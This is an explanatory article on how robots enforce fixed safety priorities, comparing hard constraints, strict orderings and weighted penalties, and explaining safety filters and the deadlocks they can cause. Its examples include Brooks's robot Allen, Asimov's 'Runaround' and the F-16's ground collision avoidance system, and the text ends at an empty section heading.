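# Fixed safety priorities in robots and their conflicts with the task

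## What does it mean for a robot to put safety before its task?

Robots that share space with people usually have at least one safety rule that takes precedence over their work. A warehouse vehicle stops when somebody steps in front of it, even if this delays the delivery, and a factory arm halts when a worker reaches into its cell. Such a priority is fixed if engineers set it in advance and the robot applies it in every situation, however important the job is. Most of the time, the rule and the job do not conflict. When they do, the robot's behavior depends largely on what the engineers meant by "safety first" and which part of the machine enforces it.

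The *state* of a delivery robot carrying a parcel across a room is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position and speed, where the furniture stands and where a person is walking. An *action* is a command to the motors, such as a speed and a steering angle. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next action from what the robot senses. Engineers may write it by hand or train a neural network to serve as one. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines a trained policy as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. The *task objective* is what the robot should achieve, in this case delivering the parcel to the far door. It can be a goal position, a quantity to keep low, such as metres driven, or a *reward*, which is a number that scores each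 action after it is taken. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, searching for the one with the highest expected sum of rewards over time.

Some of the states a robot can be in are failures, such as contact with a person. In others, no failure has happened yet, but the robot can no longer avoid one. For example, a robot moving at full speed half a metre from someone's legs may not have room to brake. The *safe set* contains the states from which the robot can still avoid failure forever, and a robot that starts in this set and never leaves it is safe. The *nominal action* is the one the policy would take without any safety rules. A safety priority affects what the robot does only when it forbids or changes the nominal action.

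### Three meanings of "safety first"

Suppose that a person stands in the middle of the room and the robot has three routes to the door.

| Route | Length | Closest approach to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 5 m | 0.3 m |
| Round the table | 9 m | 0.8 m |
| Along the far wall | 14 m | 1.2 m |

A *hard constraint* is a condition that every executed action must satisfy, however much this hinders the task. The constraint "stay at least half a metre from people" rules out the straight route. The robot then chooses between the other two routes by the task objective alone, without favouring clearance beyond half a metre, so it goes round the table.

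A *lexicographic priority* is a strict order of objectives in which no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) define it as comparing two lists of numbers from first to last, with the first entry that differs determining which list ranks higher. With clearance first and length second, the robot takes the far wall, and would still do so if that route were 140 m long. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a common way to compute such an order. The computer optimises the first objective alone, adds a constraint that protects the result, then optimises the second objective under that constraint, and so on down the list.

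The third option is to give safety a large weight. Safety is then a *soft constraint*, a condition that the robot may break at a penalty. Suppose the penalty adds a set number of metres to a route's length for each metre by which the clearance falls short of 1.2 m, and that number is the weight. With a weight of 5 the robot drives straight past the person, with 10 it goes round the table, and with 20 it follows the wall. If somebody then obstructs the wall route and lengthens it to 40 m, the robot with a weight of 20 goes round the table instead. Its behaviour no longer matches the strict order, even though its settings are the same.

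The three approaches also differ when no good route exists. If the person moves into a narrow passage and every way through comes within half a metre of them, a robot with a hard constraint waits until they leave. A robot with a strict order picks the option with the most clearance, which may well be standing still if the designer has included that as an option. The weighted robot squeezes past once the value of the delivery exceeds the penalty for passing so close.

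Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, compared strictly ordered priorities with weighted ones on a simulated delivery robot. The first priority was to avoid steps of 10 cm or more, which the robot could not reliably climb, and the second was to keep off lawns, as its operator wanted. A trained policy proposed sixteen candidate paths at a time. The experimenters adjusted these paths using either a tuned weighted sum of the step and lawn penalties or a strict order, which kept reductions in the lawn penalty from increasing the step penalty. Over 60 door-to-door trips, repeated three times, the robot completed 56 trips on average with the strict order and crossed 2.6 m of lawn per trip. With the three best weighted sums, it completed about 50 and crossed 6.3 to 6.8 m. The strict order also added roughly 9 m of driving per trip.

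Jia and How attribute this to the "finite exchange rate" that a weighted sum sets between objectives. The possible lawn cost grows with the length of the trip, so a weight that preserves the right order over 10 m may fail to do so over 60 m. On robot-arm tasks, where the costs stayed within a narrower range, a tuned weight did about as well as the strict order. This suggests that a weight can imitate a strict priority as long as the designer knows how large the competing costs can get. Training is also sensitive to the choice of weight. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cutting a safety penalty to a tenth led to violations in as many as 56% of episodes on a task of balancing a pole on a cart, while multiplying it by ten reduced the reward of simulated quadrotor drones by between 44% and 61%.

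Read literally, a strict order also sends the delivery robot on any detour, however long, to gain one more millimetre of clearance, even though sensors are not accurate to a millimetre. Jia and How therefore keep every candidate within a small tolerance of the best one at each level before moving to the next.

### Where the priority can sit

A robot's safety priority can be built into its planner, the software that compares whole routes before the robot commits to one. Because the planner considers the whole route, it can often satisfy the safety rule and complete the task. Designers could in principle list every permitted exception to the rules in advance, such as entering a bicycle lane to avoid a crash. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) calls this cumbersome and often intractable, which is why planners typically resolve such conflicts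 while the vehicle is driving. But a plan can still be unsafe if the map is wrong or if a person steps out after the planner has finished.

A *safety filter* works later, between the policy and the motors. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it consists of a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and a mechanism that replaces only the unsafe ones. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and is used to limit how fast the robot may approach danger. Engineers can add a filter to a policy even if nobody understands how the policy works. The filter still needs fresh estimates of the state, a safe alternative that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the computation fails. A basic filter also corrects only the next command, not the route, so it will brake the delivery robot in front of the person but won't compute a way around the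 table.

Designers can also build the constraint into a learned policy's training, as *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) does for a robot that shares control with a surgeon. The nominal action then already respects the constraint, to the extent that the training succeeded.

The last place is a separate safety-rated controller, which can stop the machine independently of the task software. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* describes a typical arrangement in which a sensor that detects people sends a signal to a dedicated safety input, triggering a protective stop. Universal Robots' *Glossary* distinguishes stops by when the arm loses power. In a category 1 stop, the arm brakes along its programmed path and loses power once it stands still. In a category 0 stop, it loses power immediately and each joint brakes as fast as it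 can, so the arm may leave its path. The manufacturer uses category 0 when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety electronics develop a fault.

Industrial rules make this layer compulsory. ISO 10218-2:2025, the international standard for industrial robot applications, requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions. By default, the protective stop must meet a stricter reliability grade (performance level d) than the emergency stop (performance level c).

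A single robot can have all of these, and they need not match. The planner may rank clearance above speed, while the filter enforces a minimum clearance of half a metre and the safety controller reacts only when a sensor trips.

### Allen, a robot built in layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built one of the best-known early robots with collision avoidance as the lowest layer of its control system. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) describes the design, which Brooks called a subsumption architecture. Layer 0 avoided contact with objects, layer 1 made the robot wander, and layer 2 chose distant places and headed for them. All the layers ran continuously, and Brooks added a new one only after debugging those below it. The robot was a cylinder about 17 inches across with a ring of twelve sonars. Its name, Allen, first appeared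 in print in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990).

In Brooks's architecture, higher layers could override lower ones by suppressing the inputs of their modules or inhibiting the outputs. What they actually overrode depended on which wires Brooks chose to tap. Layer 0, the bottom layer, had two responses to an obstacle. One treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force, added the forces up and turned the robot away. The other halted the robot if something lay dead ahead while it was rolling forward.

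The wandering layer replaced the first response, a pure escape command, with the sum of the repulsive force and its own desired heading. Avoidance was then only one term in the command sent to the motors, much like a soft constraint. But no higher layer had a connection to the halt reflex, which ran, in Brooks's words, "autonomously and unchanged". The higher layers could therefore change Allen's heading, but they could not make it keep rolling into something the sonars had detected straight ahead.

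Brooks reported that Allen ran for some hours without a collision, though he noted that the moving obstacles had moved slowly. Allen did get stuck, however, when a sonar error placed a goal behind a wall. It drove forward until the pull of the goal nearly balanced the push of the wall, and then stopped because the sum was too small to produce a command. After a few seconds, another module detected that Allen was idle and started a search for a new corridor. The two forces had not changed, but Allen got away because it received a different goal.

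### The robot that circled the pool

Isaac Asimov described almost the same failure four decades earlier in *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942). Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool seventeen miles away, and hours later they find it running in circles round the pool. Speedy obeys three laws. It may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first or second.

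As written, the laws form a strict ranking, and Shakerinava and colleagues mention them as a reminder of what lexicographic objectives look like. Under such a ranking, Speedy would not have circled the pool. The command to fetch selenium ranks above self-protection, so Speedy would have gone to the pool however much corrosive gas was there. The third law would have mattered only in choosing between equally good ways of carrying out the command, for example by favouring the side of the pool with less gas. If the ranks were reversed, Speedy would not have circled near the pool either, because it would have kept away from the gas.

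Speedy moves in a circle because the laws in the story work as weights, called "potentials". The manufacturer had strengthened the third law because Speedy was expensive, and the order was weak because one of the engineers had given it casually. The order pulls Speedy towards the pool with roughly constant strength, while the danger pushes it away more strongly as it gets closer. The two are equal at some distance from the pool, and the points at that distance form a circle.

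Speedy's position depends on how firmly it was given its order. A hard limit on danger could also hold a robot on a ring, but a firmer order would not move that ring. Speedy backs away when the engineers release more gas and drifts in again as the gas clears, and one of them concludes that "we can only change the position of balance". The first law frees the robot when one engineer walks out into lethal heat. The danger to a human being outweighs both other laws, so the first law behaves like a strict priority. Asimov's machine thus has a ranking in its written rules but a trade-off between the lower two laws in its circuits. Real designers can make the same mistake when they state a priority in words and implement it as a number.

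### How the conflict shows itself

Allen getting stuck in front of the wall is an example of *deadlock*, in which safety rules hold one or more robots at a standstill before they reach their goal. Kushwaha and Biron still list it as an open problem for hard safety filters. Strict priorities do not prevent it. Three of Jia and How's simulated trips failed because the robot followed the locally preferred surface into a dead end and could not climb back onto the pavement.

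A robot can also do nothing from the start. With only layer 0 running, Allen fully satisfied its one rule by finding an empty space and staying there until somebody approached. Jia and How dealt with a milder version of this problem. A robot can easily lower its safety cost by retreating along its path, so they blocked adjustments of that kind.

Stopping can do harm. Engineers give most machines a *fallback state*, which the machine enters when it cannot continue safely, and this state is usually a stop. A delivery robot that halts half a metre from a person follows its safety rule, but if it does so in a fire exit during an evacuation, it also blocks the way out.

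Finally, people may switch the safety rule off. The industrial standard (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses on muting protective devices, which means suspending them automatically for part of a work cycle, and on overriding them. Some suspension is therefore normal and regulated in industry. A worker whose robot stops every few minutes for no visible reason has a motive to suspend the protections more than the standard allows.

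## How does a safety filter override the task?

A safety filter checks the robot's actions in every control cycle, typically many times a second. The task policy proposes an action, the filter tests where that action would lead, and the motors receive either the proposed action or a permitted replacement. In many designs, the replacement is the permitted action closest to the proposed one. As Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) explain in *The Safety Filter*, both the test and the replacement rely on a fallback policy, a known way of keeping the robot out of danger. The fallback must always be available, even if the robot never uses it.

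Neither the test nor the fallback refers to the task, so engineers can design the filter before they know what job the robot will do. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers do not need to verify the filter again when the policy changes.

### Why avoiding a collision now is not enough

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it would have to brake at roughly 167 times the acceleration of gravity to stop in time. A filter that checked only for contact would keep approving actions until the crash was unavoidable.

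The filter therefore has to keep the robot inside the safe set, where failure is still avoidable. For a vehicle heading straight at a wall, this set has a simple formula. At speed v and with a maximum deceleration a, the vehicle needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If the wall is d metres away, the state is safe as long as

2ad − v² ≥ 0.

A robot that can brake at 2 m/s² may travel at up to 2 m/s when it is one metre from a wall. At 2.5 m/s it needs 1.56 m to stop, so it will crash whatever it does.

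A filter can also protect only part of the safe set, provided that from every state in that part some action keeps the robot inside it. Small sets of this kind are easy to find, but large ones are much harder. For example, if nothing else in the room moves, the positions in which the robot stands still without touching anything form such a set, though Hsu and colleagues note that some customers would not accept a robot that never moves. An ideal filter protects the entire safe set and changes only actions that would take the robot out of it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this a perfect, or least-restrictive, filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Nobody can compute it for most robots of practical interest, so engineers approximate it.

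### Control barrier functions

One approximation uses a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the protected set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The robot stays inside if h never falls below zero. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo found the condition for this: whenever h is zero, its rate of change dh/dt must not be negative. This condition restricts the robot too late, because it allows full speed right up to the edge. Imposing it everywhere is too strict, because the robot could then never move closer to an obstacle, even from across the room.

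Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the compromise behind modern barrier filters:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

Here α is a positive constant, although the general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly, but near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. If h always falls as fast as the inequality allows, it shrinks as h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. If a disturbance pushes the robot outside, h becomes negative and the same inequality forces it to rise, which drives the robot back.

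The function h counts as a control barrier function (CBF) only if, in every state, the motors can carry out at least one action that satisfies the inequality. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in each cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all actions u, subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

Here u_nom is the nominal action. In the robot models that these filters use, dh/dt depends linearly on u, so the constraint divides the possible actions along a straight line or a flat plane. If the nominal action is on the permitted side, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest point on the boundary. Finding that point means solving a quadratic program, and with one constraint and no motor limits, the solution is a short formula.

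For example, a point robot at position x sets its own velocity u, in metres per second. An obstacle fills a disc of radius 1 m around the origin. The goal is at (3, 0), on the far side of the disc, and the policy steers the robot straight towards it with u_nom = 0.4(goal − x). A suitable barrier function is h = ‖x‖² − 1, whose rate of change is 2x·u.

When the robot is at (−2, 0), h is 3 and the nominal action is (2, 0), or 2 m/s directly towards the disc. For a velocity with components u₁ and u₂, dh/dt is −4u₁. The constraint becomes −4u₁ + 3α ≥ 0, which means u₁ ≤ 0.75α. With α = 1 the filter cuts the speed to 0.75 m/s, and with α = 0.5 to 0.375 m/s. With α = 4 the limit is 3 m/s, so the filter does not intervene. The constraint does not include u₂, so the filter would not change any sideways motion. The nominal action has no sideways motion, so the robot slowly approaches the disc and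 gets no further, which is a simple case of deadlock.

The table gives the speed in m/s that the filter lets through as the robot approaches.

| Distance to the disc | Nominal speed | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.00 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 m | 1.80 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 m | 1.64 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0 m | 1.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing α trades caution against speed, but the constraint stays hard. A valuable task cannot override the limit, as it could with a penalty weight, and the permitted speed at the edge is zero in every column.

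A real robot's brakes and update rate still limit how large α can be. With α = 4, the filter first intervenes about 0.55 m from the disc, and the robot must then slow down at about 5 m/s². With α = 1 and the same starting point, the robot never has to brake harder than 0.5 m/s² once it is moving at the permitted speed. The point robot can change its velocity instantly, but a wheeled robot that can brake at only 2 m/s² could not follow the commands for α = 4. If the filter acts once every Δt seconds, Hsu and colleagues' proof requires α to be less than 1/Δt, so a controller that updates ten times a second needs α below 10.

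*Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) is a tutorial on building barrier functions for flying, legged and wheeled robots from those of much simpler models, such as point robots. But the simple model must not require motion that the motors can't produce. Zeng (2022), in *Challenges of Control Barrier Functions*, shows that the barrier constraint and the motor limits can conflict, which leaves the quadratic program with no solution. One remedy is to choose an h that accounts for braking. With h = 2ad − v² from the wall example, full braking satisfies the constraint in every safe state, so the program always has a solution.

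Engineers can also put the task into the same program. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) combines safety conditions with performance objectives this way, with cars in mind. The task condition contains a slack variable, which lets the program miss the target in return for a penalty, but the safety condition has none. In adaptive cruise control, the driver's chosen speed is the soft condition, and a minimum time gap τ to the car in front is the hard one. For a distance D and a speed v, h = D − τv. At a distance of 40 m and a required gap of two seconds, h reaches zero at 20 m/s, so the safety condition limits the car to that speed even if the driver has asked for 30.

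### Reachability filters

The barrier function for the disc was easy to guess, but for a robot with complicated dynamics, a guess may fail or protect only a small region. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, named after the equations it solves, computes the largest safe set directly.

The method treats safety as a game between the robot and an opponent who picks the worst disturbance allowed, such as a gust of wind or a slippery patch of floor, within set limits. Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, negative if x has already failed. The value V(x) is the smallest g reached from x onward when both the robot and the opponent play optimally. The states with V ≥ 0 are exactly the safe set for that model.

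To find V, the computer sets it equal to g everywhere and then repeatedly applies the update

V(x) ← min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) },

where d is the disturbance. The new value of a state is therefore either its clearance now or the clearance the robot can still secure from the next state on, whichever is smaller. The speeding car begins with a positive value because it is not touching the wall. As the updates carry the coming crash backwards in time, its value turns negative. Once the values stop changing, the filter can use them. It passes a nominal action if V would remain at or above zero even under the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the action that keeps V highest.

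This method comes closest to a perfect filter, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. On a grid with 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, far fewer than a humanoid has. Each solution also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation in Unknown and Dynamic Environments*, a 2026 dissertation, notes that a robot exploring with its own sensors would strictly need a new solution after every observation, so engineers generally keep grid methods for offline analysis.

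Faster hardware may loosen this limit. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor. Other researchers replace the grid with a neural network. Oh and colleagues list learned reachability filters for walking robots, manipulation, air traffic control and car racing. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes one that uses camera and lidar data on a Unitree G1 humanoid. These networks handle far more variables, but Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter that relies only on a learned value function has no safety guarantee. They suggest using the network to propose escape manoeuvres and checking each one in simulation while the robot runs.

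Even an exact reachability filter can interfere with the task. If the policy keeps steering the robot towards the edge of the safe set, control can switch repeatedly between the policy and the filter. Hobbs and colleagues note that this *chatter* wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. If V is smooth, it can serve as a barrier function, which slows the robot gradually instead of switching control abruptly. The robot's caution also depends on the assumed opponent. If engineers allow for a pedestrian who might lunge in any direction at any moment, the safe set may shrink until the robot can hardly move.

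### Backup filters

A backup filter needs only one escape manoeuvre and a small set of states known to be safe, called the backup set, so it doesn't have to compute the whole safe set. For a ground robot, the manoeuvre may be braking and the backup set may be standing still in a clear spot. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup set might be a circle it can fly indefinitely.

In each cycle, the filter simulates one short step of the nominal action followed by the complete escape manoeuvre. If the simulated robot reaches the backup set without failing, the nominal action goes ahead. If not, the robot starts the manoeuvre that passed the test in the previous cycle. The robot therefore always has a tested escape manoeuvre, provided it had one at the start. This is an example of the *Simplex architecture*, in which a monitor switches between an unverified controller that performs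 the task and a simpler backup controller.

The F-16 fighter has carried a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. To avoid a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out in a tight turn in May 2016 and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

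The developers of this system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The manoeuvre must not start during aerial refuelling, for example, or during a landing. To decide how late it could start, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The developers then did not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. Hobbs and colleagues report that the order of requirements was critical to the system's acceptance.

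How cautious a backup filter is depends heavily on its escape manoeuvre. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs on a simulated highway. The car's own lane was clear, the next lane held a moving obstacle, and the escape manoeuvre was a change to an empty lane beyond it. *Model predictive shielding*, which follows the routine above, tested whether the car could still make this lane change after another 0.05 seconds of normal driving. *Backup CBF* used the simulated escape to build barrier constraints for a quadratic program. Both intervened although the car could have driven straight on, and the nominal controller drove the car only 67.5% and 60.8% of the time, respectively. The third design, *gatekeeper*, searched up to six seconds ahead for the latest moment at which the car could still switch to the escape, and it never intervened.

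These figures are averages over only five trials, but the cause is clearly that the first two designs judge the present action by whether an escape started almost immediately would work. In other settings, the same difference can determine whether a robot reaches its goal at all. Computation time was not a problem, since model predictive shielding took 2.6 milliseconds on average, gatekeeper 3.6 and Backup CBF 27.9, all within the 50 milliseconds between updates. The car model had eight state variables, more than a reachability grid can usually handle. However, gatekeeper depends on a longer forecast, and forecasts generally become less accurate further ahead.

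### What the guarantees assume

Each of these filters comes with a proof that the specified failure will not happen if the robot starts inside the protected set, its model and sensors are accurate enough, and its motors and brakes deliver the required force. Hsu and colleagues compare these conditions to the *operational design domain* of a self-driving car, the roads, weather and other circumstances its makers designed it for.

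First, the filter's model may be wrong. Suppose that the disc in the example is a virtual boundary around a smaller object, and that a sloping floor makes the point robot drift towards it at 0.1 m/s, which the model leaves out. With α = 1 the robot comes to rest about 9.5 cm inside the boundary, and with α = 4 about 2.5 cm inside, because a larger α also pushes the robot back more strongly. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, under disturbances, the filter guarantees only that the robot stays within a relaxed version of the original safe set. Engineers can compensate by drawing the boundary further out if they know how large the error may be. Reachability filters include a bound on disturbances from the start, but their guarantee ends when a real disturbance exceeds that bound.

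Some filters replace the bound with a probability, such as 99.9% confidence that the robot will stay safe. This makes them less cautious, but it also means they can fail even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but troubling for a car, where rare events are often the dangerous ones.

Sensing errors shift the boundary by the same amount. If the point robot's position estimate is 20 cm too far from the disc, the filter will let the robot go 20 cm past the boundary. Objects the robot cannot see are harder to allow for. Hsu and colleagues prove that a simple backup filter is enough in an unmapped building where nothing else moves, provided it ensures that the robot can always stop within the space its sensors have confirmed to be free. The robot then has to slow down before every blind corner. The proof does not cover a person who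 walks out from behind the corner, and even a stopped robot is safe only if nothing runs into it.

Bad data can also make the filter dangerous. If the F-16's navigation unit failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. The system therefore monitors the components it depends on and does not start a manoeuvre when one of them has failed.

The filters assume a braking force that a wet floor may not provide. The robot that approaches a wall at 2 m/s starts to brake one metre away, relying on a deceleration of 2 m/s². If the floor allows only half of that, the robot needs two metres to stop and hits the wall at 1.4 m/s. All three kinds of filter would have allowed the approach if they had used the dry-floor figure. A filter that used the wet-floor figure would prevent the crash, but it would also limit the robot to 1.4 m/s at that distance even when the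 floor is dry.

Engineers often settle such choices by judgement. In *Applied Safety Critical Control*, Gurriet (2020) observed that very little of the theory was used in practice and that safety margins typically came from experience or rules of thumb.

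## Why does a robot that always avoids collisions get stuck?

A collision rule forbids some of a robot's movements but does not find a path around the obstacle. If the task controller steers straight ahead and the rule forbids that movement, the robot may only be able to stand still. It can stay there indefinitely, even though it is safe and all its software is working as designed. How easily this happens depends on the shape of the obstacle, the location of the goal, and whether nearby people and robots make room.

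### Forces that cancel

Engineers met this problem early, in a method that the roboticist Oussama Khatib described in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (1986). In Khatib's controller, the goal attracts the robot and every obstacle repels it, more strongly as the robot gets closer. The robot follows the sum of these forces. The forces are like the slopes of a landscape, called an *artificial potential field*, in which obstacles are hills and the goal is the lowest point. The robot always moves downhill, which takes very little computation because it never has to search a map. But the landscape can contain other hollows, called *local minima*, where the attraction and repulsion cancel. If a robot in one of these is moved slightly, it rolls back. Brooks's robot Allen stopped in front of a wall for essentially this reason.

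Suppose a goal 4.5 m away, behind a long flat wall, pulls a robot with 0.4 units of force per metre of distance. The robot stops where the wall pushes back with 1.8 units. If somebody nudges it 10 cm to the side, the wall still pushes straight back, and the goal pulls the robot sideways with 0.04 units, towards the spot where it was stuck. If the obstacle is instead a round post of radius 1 m, and the robot stops half a metre from its surface, the same nudge also changes the direction of the push, which now moves the robot sideways, away from that spot, with 0.12 units. This is three times the pull back, so the robot goes round the post.

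The method is still in use, and robots that use it still get stuck. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) steer robot arms with virtual springs, one pulling the hand to its next target and others pushing it away from obstacles, people and other arms. An arm gets stuck when these forces cancel out before it reaches the target. The software detects this by subtracting the strength of the resultant force from the sum of the strengths of the individual forces. For two opposing forces of 40 newtons, the sum is 80 newtons and the resultant is zero, so the difference is 80. When an arm rests at its target, almost no force acts on it, so the difference is close to zero. The test therefore distinguishes a stuck arm from one that has finished, but freeing the stuck arm requires a further rule.

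### The disc and the ellipse

A barrier filter can stop a robot in the same way, although it exerts no force. The point robot from the earlier example has its goal at (3, 0), behind a disc of radius 1 m around the origin. It approaches along the centre line and stops at (−1, 0), on the edge of the disc. Its nominal velocity there still points straight into the disc, so the filter cancels all of it. Control theorists call such a point an *undesired equilibrium* because the filtered robot stays there without having reached its goal.

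On a disc, a real robot would hardly ever stay at this point. Suppose it touches the edge slightly off the centre line, and let θ be the angle between its position and (−1, 0), seen from the centre of the disc. The filter removes the part of the nominal velocity that points into the disc and keeps the part that runs along the edge. What remains is

dθ/dt = 1.2 sin θ,

where 1.2 is the controller's gain of 0.4 times the 3 m between the disc's centre and the goal. A small offset therefore grows, at first exponentially. A robot that starts 1 cm off the centre line slides round the disc and leaves the edge after about 4.7 seconds, and one that starts 1 mm off needs about 6.6 seconds. The equilibrium is *unstable*, so it costs the robot some time and nothing more.

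If the disc is stretched into an ellipse that extends 1 m to the left and right of the origin and 3 m above and below it, the robot still halts at (−1, 0), but a sideways offset no longer frees it. As the robot slides along an edge, this controller always moves it in the direction that reduces its distance to the goal. On the disc, any sidestep from (−1, 0) brings the robot closer, but on the ellipse a sidestep takes it further away, so it slides back.

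The change occurs when the obstacle's edge at (−1, 0) has the same curvature as the circle through that point centred on the goal. This circle has a radius of 4 m, so its curvature is 1/4. An edge that bends more sharply runs inside the circle on both sides of the point, nearer to the goal, while a flatter edge runs outside it.

| Obstacle | Curvature at (−1, 0) | Distance to goal after a 0.5 m sidestep (4 m before) | Result |
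|---|---|---|---|
| Disc, radius 1 m | 1 | 3.90 m | Robot slides off |
| Ellipse, half-height 3 m | 1/9 | 4.02 m | Robot slides back |
| Flat wall | 0 | 4.03 m | Robot slides back |

The trap covers almost the whole front of the ellipse. A robot that touches the edge anywhere within 2.78 m of the centre line slides to (−1, 0) and stays there. A more distant goal would free it. With the goal at (9, 0), the comparison circle has a radius of 10 m and a curvature of 1/10, which is less than 1/9, so the robot slides round the end of the ellipse. A flat wall traps the robot wherever the goal is.

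### What is known about these traps

The constant α, which sets how fast the robot may approach, drops out of this comparison because h, and therefore αh, is zero on the edge. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that, in general, neither the choice of α nor the choice of barrier function for a given obstacle affects where the undesired equilibria lie. For a point robot and a filter that weights all directions equally, these equilibria lie exactly where the nominal controller drives straight into the obstacle, at right angles to its edge. Increasing α therefore lets the robot approach faster but does not remove the points where it can get stuck.

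Mestres and colleagues also counted the equilibria for systems with two state variables. Around an obstacle of limited size there are 2l − 1 of them, where l is the number of *saddles*, points that attract the robot from some directions and repel it in others. The disc has one equilibrium, a saddle. The ellipse has three, namely the trap at (−1, 0) and a saddle 2.78 m to each side of it. They also constructed an obstacle with an inward bend that traps the robot under any stabilising controller.

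Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, had earlier analysed a close relative of the filter, the program that combines a hard safety condition with a soft task condition. The task condition asks for a steady decrease in a goal function V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. For a point robot, they showed that equilibria on the edge can occur only where V and h change fastest along the same line. At such a point the gradients satisfy ∇V = c∇h for some number c ≥ 0, and the equilibrium is stable if

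H_V − cH_h > 0,

where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives. Geometrically, this compares curvatures again, those of the contour lines of V and of the obstacle.

In one example, robots got stuck on a round obstacle, a disc of radius 1.5 with its centre 3 units above the goal. The goal function counted sideways errors six times as heavily as vertical ones, so its contour lines were narrow ellipses. At the top of the disc, the contour curves more sharply than the disc itself (a curvature of 1.33 compared with 0.67). Robots that came from above settled there, and even one that started well to the side, at (4, 4), did not reach the goal. A round obstacle is harmless only if the controller has no strong preference for one direction.

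Several obstacles together can form a trap that none would form alone. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) extends the conditions to points where the edges of overlapping obstacles meet. Two discs of radius 1 m, centred 0.8 m above and 0.8 m below the origin, overlap and leave a notch at (−0.6, 0). A robot heading for (3, 0) slides around either disc if it meets the outer side. If it meets an inner side, it slides into the notch and gets stuck, because each disc blocks the way around the other.

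A robot can also miss its goal without getting stuck. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly the simplest case, a linear system with two state variables, a controller that works well by itself, and a single straight safety boundary. With the safety filter added, the system can still oscillate or run away along the boundary forever without crossing it. The filter regulates motion towards the boundary, but motion along it follows from the system's own dynamics and is unstable in some systems. The filter's gain affects which states the system can recover from. In one lightly damped example, the set of these states has a closed outline when the gain is below about 0.30 and an open one above it. Even above that value, some safe starting states never lead back to the goal.

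On the disc, sensor noise and wheel slip shake a stuck robot loose. *Eliminating Persistent Boundary Residence via Matrosov-Type Auxiliary Functions* (Han, Wang and Wang, 2026) explains that they fail at a stable equilibrium because the robot returns after any small displacement. If a robot on the ellipse slips 10 cm to the side, the offset halves about every three seconds. Noise would have to move the robot nearly 2.8 m along the edge to free it.

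### Changing the filter or the controller

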